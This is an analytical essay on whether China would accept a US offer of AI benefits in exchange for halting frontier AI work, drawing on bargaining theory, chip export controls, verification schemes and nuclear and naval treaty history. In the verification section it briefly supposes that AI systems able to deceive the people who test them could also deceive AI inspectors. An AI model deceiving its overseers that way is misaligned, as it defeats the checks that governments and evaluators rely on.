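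Percentages measure the difference between two models' scores, which can be small even when the difference in time is large. If one model scores 94 out of 100 on a test and another scores 97, the better lab may have needed half a year to get from 94 to 97. A test that both models nearly complete also reveals little about how they would do on harder work. Percentages are therefore much more useful for choosing a cheap model for a company than for judging who would reach superintelligence first.

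Measuring the gap in months is also difficult because labs release models at intervals, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores between two American models released in January and May. Matching it with the stronger American model gives a lag of four months, and matching it with the weaker one gives eight. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to each country's results, which would give a lag somewhere in between. The choice of method can therefore make a difference as large as the one between Epoch AI's shortest gap and CAISI's estimate.

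CAISI compares publicly released models, so its figure leaves out those that labs withhold from the public, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the gap between the strongest systems in each country, including secret ones, and outsiders cannot measure that gap.

It is also unclear how large a gap would make China give up. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so Chinese labs have stayed close for three years without ever leading. If catching up means overtaking, this record suggests a fairly low p. But if staying seven months behind is good enough for China's purposes, it already has most of W and little reason to accept the deal. Which case applies depends on whether a lead of several months would be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks it might be during a rapid takeoff,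 but this would affect China's answer only if its leaders thought so too.

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, an eight-month lead will contain more progress than it did in 2024. But the current lead is still about a third of the two years Aschenbrenner asked for, and he had already allowed for faster progress when he chose that figure.

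tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and help from American models. Nobody knows the proportions, but they matter a great deal to the bargain, because Washington can hope to cut off what comes from America. In November it tried to cut off more.

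### The November rule on overseas chips

Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has used a licensing rule to restrict the large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent from overseas data centers with advanced American chips. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping Chinese labs from distilling their models.

Reports of the effects so far come mostly from unnamed sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months if it loses its overseas computing power. Z.ai had not yet released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November. One source blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could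 push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the outlook for China's developers as "dire", and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that their models could fall up to nine months behind.

Doubling the time between releases would less than double the lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model starts four months behind the American frontier. With a release every six months, the company is ten months behind just before its next model and seven on average. With a release every 12 months, it is 16 months behind at worst and ten on average. The real effect could be larger, since a lab with less computing power would probably also build weaker models. But even the longest lag in this example is well short of two years. Moonshot's forecast also assumes that it loses its overseas access completely, which a licensing rule might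 not achieve.

China also does not depend on Moonshot. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions against a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. If ten labs each had an independent 5% chance of catching up, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. Their chances are not independent, however, because a chip shortage hurts all of them at once. The November rule should therefore reduce p by more than a setback at one company would. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size.

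Graylin and Anthropic disagree about how long the effect lasts. Graylin believes that export controls speed up Chinese chip development, and that as the two industries separate, the United States will have less leverage in future negotiations. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge American and allied leadership. It cites a study which estimates that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, and argues that this advantage will compound as AI does more of the research.

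The two views may apply to different periods, since Amodei expects chip controls to slow China for only a few years. If so, Beijing would take the later period into account from the start, because p is China's chance of catching up eventually. Chinese leaders who expect to have competitive domestic chips by the early 2030s would not see a 12-month gap in 2027 as final unless they thought the United States would reach superintelligence first.

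## Could either side trust the other to keep the deal?

Chinese leaders might conclude that they cannot catch up and that the American offer is better than continuing to race. They would still have to believe that Washington would honor the deal for decades after China gave up the program that led Washington to make the offer. If they didn't, the two countries would have a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would help both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

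In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Governments sometimes misjudge each other and have reasons to bluff, but Fearon shows that a bargain can fail even when they understand each other perfectly. He compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather leave the other alone than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can make a believable promise. Repeated dealings keep many business partners honest, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been shot can't punish the betrayal later.

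Promises are also hard to believe when the concession itself gives power to the side that receives it. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides had clearly wished to avoid it.

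Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of failed bargain to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that expects to grow stronger may need to promise concessions over many years to avoid a fight now. Once it is strong, it has no reason to make the remaining concessions, and the other side knows this from the start.

### After China stops

Under the later deal, the United States is the side that grows stronger. In the previous section's example, the offer is worth 40 to China, catching up is worth 100, failing is worth −20, and China has a 40% chance of catching up. Carrying on is therefore worth 28 on average, less than the offer, so China would sign if it trusted the promise completely.

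Once China stopped, its engineers would find other work and its chips would age, while the American labs kept going. Suppose that after two years China would have only a 20% chance of catching up if it started again. Starting again would be worth 0.2 × 100 minus 0.8 × 20, or 4. Washington could then cut the benefits from 40 to 5, and China would still do better to accept the cut than to start again. Washington might do this without malice, because Congress wanted to save money or a president wanted concessions on Taiwan. Beijing can work this out before signing, so it will value the offer at much less than 40.

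The previous section treated q, the chance that the United States keeps its promises, as fixed. But q probably falls as the American lead grows, because a stronger United States has less to lose by breaking its word. The table compares a promise that China fully trusts with one from which it expects nothing.

| China's chance of catching up | Worth of carrying on | If China trusts the promise (40) | If it expects nothing (0) |
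|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 40% | 28 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 20% | 4 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 10% | −8 | Accepts | Accepts |

With these numbers, whether China signs depends on trust when its chance is between about 17% and 50%. Below that, China signs even if it expects to receive nothing, because trying and failing would be worse. An overwhelming lead can therefore get China to sign without a believable promise, but that is closer to surrender than to a trade. This result also assumes that China loses only the benefits if it is cheated. If a broken promise were worth −20 instead, China would keep trying however small its chance.

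The United States would have some reasons to keep its word. Once a drug design or an AI model exists, another copy costs very little, so Washington would save almost nothing by withholding it. A nuclear-armed country that felt cheated would be dangerous, and America's other partners would see whether it kept the deal. These reasons are strongest for benefits that cost little to share. A promise not to interfere in Chinese politics would be much easier to break quietly, and a country with no remaining rivals would have less need for a good reputation.

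### How steady is American policy?

Chip export rules offer some evidence of how long American policy toward China lasts. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. It formally rescinded most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and in the meantime it was unclear whether parts of it still applied.

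Policy on particular chips changed faster. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the American limits for China. It allowed them again in July and then announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December Trump decided to allow the stronger H200, and on 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a BIS statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

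The House Foreign Affairs Committee moved in the opposite direction that month, advancing the AI Overwatch Act, which would give each chamber of Congress 30 days to review chip licenses and potentially block them. The bill would also require the government to refuse licenses for anything more powerful than the H200, according to Tech Policy Press. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that January's developments "sent mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to accomplish.

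From December to May the administration approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million advanced chips that sellers had asked to ship to Chinese companies, according to committee figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). On 31 May BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed licenses, as they had since November 2023.

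In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also rationing them. In August James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips Washington had licensed for ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside the mainland.

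The November rule on overseas data centers came three months later. Operators that already supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". In January, BIS had explained how chip sales helped American technology. When it announced the new rule in November, it noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026).

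None of this broke a promise to China, because Washington had not promised it chips. Several of the changes favored China, though Morrison Foerster finds a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". So the record is weak evidence that the United States would cheat on a formal agreement, but better evidence that access granted one year may not last into the next, even under the same president. A treaty would be more stable than a licensing policy, but the later deal would have to outlast several presidents, and Chinese officials know that NATO helped overthrow Libya's government after Libya gave up its weapons program.

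### Making the promise harder to break

The two sides could trade benefits for restraint in small stages. China might close one training site, receive a year of medicines and computing time, and then close the next, so neither side would risk more than one stage at a time. The International Monetary Fund pays loans in installments for much the same reason. An American-led consortium also sent North Korea fuel oil each year in return for a freeze on its reactors, until that agreement collapsed in 2002.

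Powell's analysis gives this idea some support. In a model by Fearon, two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength, and they never fight as long as each small concession shifts the balance only slightly. Powell shows that bargaining can break down if one concession shifts it a lot, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Closing China's last frontier lab could be a concession of that kind. Even if every concession is small, the side that gives way in the model does no better than if it had fought, because its rival keeps asking for a little more.

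Washington could also hand over things it cannot take back, such as chips, drug designs or copies of AI models. Fearon describes an old version of this in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains to give them less reason to attack. But because Washington could not reverse such transfers, a country could leave the agreement and keep what it had received, as O'Keefe worries.

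The two sides' interests conflict directly over chip design. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose chips that stop working unless their supplier regularly renews a cryptographic license, mainly to make smuggled chips useless. But if China received such chips under the later deal, Washington could switch them off, so China would want chips without the feature. A model that China owned outright would be safe from this, but it would soon be out of date.

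Shared ownership has a mixed record. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have jointly owned Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, since the 1970s. Iran bought a 10% indirect stake in a similar French-led company, Eurodif, in 1975, but after its revolution France refused to deliver the enriched uranium. Western governments likewise froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. If China owned a fifth of a data center in Texas, it would rely on American courts and electricity. A data center on its own soil, or in a country Washington could not easily pressure, would give it much more protection.

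The two sides could also use an outside custodian. In 1981, with Algeria as the go-between, the United States moved billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets to an escrow account at the Bank of England, to be released once Iran freed its American hostages. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. A custodian for AI could hold copies of the best American models, along with chips to run them, and release them to China if Washington stopped deliveries. This would be harder than storing fuel, because the custodian would need every new model as it came out and would have to protect its copies from thieves and possibly from the United States.

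China would probably put most trust in its own ability to restart AI development. If it kept its chips and research teams together, an American government that broke the deal would risk China resuming its work. But the faster China could restart, the less Washington could trust it to keep the deal.

### How would Washington know that China had stopped?

Verification means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. Each side could start by looking for data centers, since a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. A government could build one underground, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as usual and could raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

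Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, and China would presumably keep many of those chips for ordinary AI services. Inspectors could count the chips, compare the count with sales records and install tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. They would also have to confirm that chips reported as scrap were no longer in use.

The chips themselves could help. A chip can estimate its position from how long signals take to reach it from known places. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, enough to show that the chip has moved from Malaysia to China but not which building in Shanghai it is in. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that need permission to switch from running models to training them. These measures would be easiest with American chips. China would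 have to agree to put the same features in Huawei's chips, and the United States would want to check that they worked.

Inspectors could check a small random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. Suppose China declares a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors could reliably tell what a chip had been doing, a random check of 150 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20,000. The harder problems are finding chips that China never declared, which sampling would miss, and reading a chip's recent work without exposing company or military secrets.

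Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Each government would have to trust an inspector it may not have built, and if AI systems can deceive the people who test them, they may be able to deceive inspectors too.

Some forms of cheating would leave much less to find. A developer can spread training across several sites, and modern reinforcement learning has a model attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Research into better methods needs fewer chips than a full training run. Situational Awareness attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thinks somebody could explain the essential recipe in an hour's call. If better methods cut the number of chips a run needs by two-thirds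 each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips when China signs would take about 11,000 two years later, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects. China could also skip the training by stealing an American model.

The faster AI research moves, the more a missed violation matters. Suppose research ran ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. If inspectors took a month to detect a violation and governments took two more to respond, the violator would have made two and a half years of ordinary progress. A large American lead makes such a violation less dangerous, but the risk would return if the United States used part of that lead for a long safety pause.

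### Before anyone signs

China might not wait for the offer. Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing strength. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Fearon considers such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept whatever Russia did.

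In Powell's model, an expected shift in power leads to war only if it is large enough. Suppose China has an even chance of winning a conflict today, and the conflict would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Fighting now is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the total, to China. If America's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%, America will be able to demand 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. That would leave China with 36%, so China does better by fighting now. If America's chance will rise only to 70%, China would keep 44%, so it does better by waiting.

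In general, a patient state fights if **D(1 − d) > d**, where D is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the share that fighting destroys. If war would destroy half of everything or more, as a nuclear war surely would, no rise is large enough to make the state fight. But if sabotage would destroy only 5%, a rise of just over five percentage points is enough. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a deliberate nuclear war over AI and much more reason to expect sabotage, although sabotage could escalate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also applies Fearon's theory to AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of preemptive war before one state builds superintelligence, and that commitment problems are an important part of that risk.

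China's leaders might risk a conflict rather than accept a settlement, even if that was bad for their country. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer conflict to a good settlement if the settlement would make the faction more likely to lose power at home. China's leaders could face that risk if they had promised national greatness and then agreed to give up frontier AI.

Washington would also have trouble proving how far ahead it was. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and the details of Japan's plans would have helped them defend themselves. The American government would have the same problem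 if it tried to demonstrate a secret AI cyberweapon to Beijing.

Aschenbrenner's offer is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack, and he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" initially. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further and argue that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone from getting a decisive lead. If one country came close to dominance, or risked losing control of its AI, they expect its rivals would disable the project. In March 2025 they named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They write that China "would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates".

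Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attacks on a rival's AI projects could escalate. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt the training data or quietly make a training run go wrong. If that failed, a government could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data center. The last step would be to threaten things that had nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this situation and want to make it safer. They propose that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centers away from cities and agree not to fortify them. The threat of attack would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show that a data center was only serving customers.

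The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. A missile launch is hard to miss, but the decisive step in AI could be an improved algorithm inside one company, so a rival might attack too early or find out too late. An attack on a data center also does much less damage than a nuclear strike. The owner may have copies of the model elsewhere and could resume work in months, a setback it might accept for a chance at dominance. The attacker would also have to expect retaliation. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Texas could start a war between nuclear powers, so Washington might reasonably doubt that Beijing would order one.

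Covert attacks carry less risk of war, but they make a poor threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. If American engineers mistake it for a software bug, they will fix the problem and carry on undeterred. Sabotage can still delay their work, and China might settle for that.

These weaknesses make it doubtful that MAIM would stop the United States from building a large lead. The period before the deal could still be dangerous, because China could attack even if its threats had failed to deter the United States. American AI would probably improve US defenses against hackers, and perhaps eventually against missiles. China's chance of successful sabotage would then shrink as the American lead grew, so its best time to act would be before Washington was ready to make the offer.

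## When have lagging powers given up a weapon they could have built?

Aschenbrenner believes the United States has carried out a plan like his before. In Situational Awareness, he writes that the country led the world in nuclear weapons, then offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted nonproliferation, an offer backed by American military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work."

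One way to test Aschenbrenner's claim is to ask, for each of several historical offers, how far ahead the leader was, what it offered, whether the weaker side feared the weapon itself, whether it agreed, and whether the agreement lasted. The claim is largely right about small countries and countries that relied on American protection. It is much less accurate for great powers that saw the United States as a rival, which is how China sees it now.

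### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed putting all the world's dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Countries could still run nuclear power plants under license and inspection. Once the system was fully in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

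This offer was more generous than Aschenbrenner's later deal in one respect, because the leader would eventually have given up the weapon too, but the order of the steps was much less generous. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would have had to first open its resources to a survey, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Washington could then have walked away with what it had learned. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

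An earlier American draft, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, had tried to make the risk more equal. The authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so each side would still have some if the agreement collapsed. Baruch's version gave the authority a smaller role and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. No country could veto this punishment, which might include atomic attack.

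Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. His diplomats proposed instead destroying all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, which would have disarmed only the United States. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

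Stalin's public position was softer than his actual one. That autumn he told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and he approved a proposal for permanent inspections. The historian David Holloway describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but warns that they do not show Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that "Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

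Stalin wanted the bomb and also doubted that the Americans would keep their promise, which is the commitment problem again. Inspections would have added to his distrust because they could have shown the Americans where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

The Americans also overestimated their lead. In 1944 the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right. But in 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Officials joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Zaidi and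 Dafoe think this confidence weakened support for international control, since people who expect to stay ahead see little reason to concede much.

The monopoly also gave Washington little leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes began with a hard line, but became more cooperative in late 1945 after he realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Some Americans wanted to press Moscow more directly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Washington never issued such an ultimatum, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because officials thought they had plenty of time.

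### Atoms for Peace and the Chinese bomb

The offer of peaceful benefits that Aschenbrenner has in mind came later. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed an international agency to promote nuclear energy "for the benefit of all mankind" (as quoted by the IAEA, the agency that resulted). By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for four years, and nobody expected it to disarm in return. Moscow was skeptical but eventually helped set up the agency because it did not want the United States to dominate nuclear energy worldwide.

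The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general rule. Members that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. This record is Aschenbrenner's best evidence. He is also right about American power, since Japan and West Germany could do without their own bombs partly because the United States had promised to defend them.

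But the United States created this system with the Soviet Union, not by beating it. They wrote the treaty while each had thousands of warheads, because both wanted to keep the bomb away from everyone else. Under the later deal, China would be in West Germany's position, but without an American promise to defend it.

Peaceful nuclear assistance sometimes helped countries toward a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Sharing AI models that design drugs would carry the same risk, and the models are much easier to copy than a reactor.

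China itself refused the nuclear bargain for decades. Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in 1955, during a crisis with the United States over islands near Taiwan. At first he relied on the Soviet Union, the leading power in his own camp, which promised in 1957 to supply a sample bomb but backed out in June 1959. China carried on alone and named its first bomb "596" after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. It tested the bomb in October 1964, 19 years after the first American test.

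Mao had called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, and his government denounced both the partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as attempts by the superpowers to preserve their monopoly. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China joined the treaty in 1992, only after its rules no longer threatened China's own program. The treaty recognizes China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so China kept its arsenal and promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

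China accepted a real limit in 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban made it much harder for China to catch up in warhead design. But the ban also applied to the United States, and China already had enough weapons to deter an attack.

### Taiwan and Libya

China's 1964 nuclear test frightened Taiwan's government into starting a secret weapons program. By 1972 American intelligence estimated that Taiwan's new research reactor, the same Canadian model that India used, could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes this estimate in its collection of declassified documents.

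The United States could offer Taiwan continued protection and nuclear cooperation, or threaten to withdraw them, but it still needed more than a decade to get Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons program. In 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all work on reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. American inspectors found suspicious activities the next year, and Taiwan made a second promise. It made a third in 1978, after they found signs of secret uranium enrichment. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

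The work continued anyway. Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, before Beijing or Washington could stop it, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). But Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of the program's senior engineers, was a CIA informant, and in January 1988 the agency brought him and his family to the United States. Chiang, by then president, died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program. Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that American specialists dismantled a plutonium plant and oversaw the removal of nuclear material. Taiwan also shut down its reactor and is not known to have tried again.

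Chang told Cheung that he had feared a nuclear program would provoke a Chinese attack. Taiwan's leaders, who ran the program for two decades, were evidently less afraid of the weapon than he was, and gave it up because they needed American support more than the bomb. Washington has no comparable leverage over Beijing, because it can't threaten to stop defending China. It would also struggle to get American inspectors into Chinese laboratories year after year, or to recruit an informant as well placed as Chang.

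Libya was isolated and under sanctions when it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but was still years from a weapon. In talks with Muammar Gaddafi's government, the United States and Britain offered an end to sanctions and normal relations. The invasion of Iraq that March may have alarmed Gaddafi, though he had been looking for a way out of the sanctions since the 1990s. There is little sign that he feared nuclear weapons themselves.

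Libya handed over its nuclear equipment, and Washington restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Five years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. NATO was acting under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians, and the 2003 deal included no promise to defend him against a revolt. Keeping the nuclear program might not have saved him either, because it was so far from producing a bomb. But within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade. If Washington promised Beijing noninterference, Chinese leaders would want to know whether the promise still held during an uprising.

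### The Washington Naval Treaty

The most encouraging precedent for a deal between rivals is an agreement to limit battleships. In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building large warships for ten years. He named the ships that each country would scrap or leave unfinished. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then be fixed at a ratio of 10:10:6. Japan signed in February 1922, although it could have built many more ships.

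The American lead lay mostly in the ships the United States was expected to build. The Japanese delegation calculated that for every 100 units of existing American naval strength, Britain had 147 and Japan 70.5, the historian Tadashi Nakatani writes in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922*. But the United States had the largest economy and could best afford to keep building. Japan's naval budget had grown from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and Japan's economy shrank by more than 8% that year, according to the naval historian John Maurer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Maurer quotes Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who had championed the buildup, as saying he was at his "wit's end."

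President Warren Harding intended to use this advantage. He told a journalist that he would talk "sweetly and patiently" at first, but that if the other powers refused, the United States would race. The threat probably helped, and in that sense the treaty supports the idea of bargaining from strength. But Harding was also offering to stop American construction. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō saw that the United States would have to shrink its own fleet, making it less of a threat to Japan.

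Katō's planners believed that Japan needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. He accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. Maurer thinks the deal left Japan dominant in the region. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed the terms Japan would accept.

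Japan signed the agreement limiting battleships because it expected to lose an expensive race, and the agreement gave it some of the security it had wanted the ships for. It didn't have to believe that battleships were too dangerous to exist. A China indifferent to the dangers of AI could accept a limit on it for much the same reasons.

The agreement held for more than a decade, though competition continued in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. When Katō Tomosaburō agreed to it in Washington, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji swore that "war with America starts today!" Katō Kanji's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions. A gunman shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi soon after he won approval for the London treaty, and he died months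 later.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Ambassador Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted Japan's right to leave. Hull (1934) said in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that disarmament could succeed only through "agreements voluntarily entered into." The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan secretly built the two most powerful battleships in the world.

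Aschenbrenner thinks this treaty reduced stability, but according to the Naval Institute article, historians now generally think the naval treaties improved relations and saved money while they lasted. Both views may be right, but about different years. Fourteen years of restraint might also be very valuable in AI, if researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

### Did rivals ever accept?

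| Case | The leader's advantage | What it offered | Did the weaker side fear the weapon? | Did it agree? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | A monopoly, which lasted four years | International control, with American bombs given up last | Apparently not | No | No agreement |
| China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 19 years between first tests | Peaceful technology for countries without bombs | Not in public | In 1992, keeping its bombs | Yes |
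| Taiwan, 1988 | Overwhelming | Continued protection | Less than losing American support | Yes, under pressure | Yes |
| Libya, 2003 | Overwhelming | An end to isolation | Little sign of it | Yes | Libya disarmed; its government fell in 2011 |
| Japan, 1922 | A larger economy | American cuts and limits on island bases | No, it feared the cost and the American fleet | Yes, at 60% | Until 1936 |

Taiwan and Libya gave up their nuclear weapons programs, while the Soviet Union and China refused limits on theirs until they had the bomb. Japan, a great power, accepted an inferior position at sea, but it kept a large fleet and got the United States to stop building too. No rival great power in these cases agreed to go without a weapon while the leader kept it. The later deal would require China to do that if frontier AI is as militarily important as Aschenbrenner believes.

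These cases are too few to establish a rule. Israel and Pakistan both received American aid and built nuclear weapons anyway, so dependence on a stronger power does not guarantee that a country will give up the weapon. The Soviet answer in 1946 may also have depended on Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian who speculates that if he had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating toward the United States. They also suggest that a deal would have been easier to find if the two sides had been equally strong, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner's plan assumes.

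Fear of the weapon itself does not seem to have decided any of these cases, which supports the view that China might sign a later deal even if it does not fear AI. But the governments that signed wanted American protection, relief from sanctions or a smaller American fleet. That deal would give China none of these, except perhaps relief if Washington lifts its export controls.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

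The nuclear monopoly may have been a much weaker advantage than a large AI lead would be. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and its shrinking army could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. If superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power, as Aschenbrenner expects, Stalin's refusal is weak evidence of how China would respond to such a lead.

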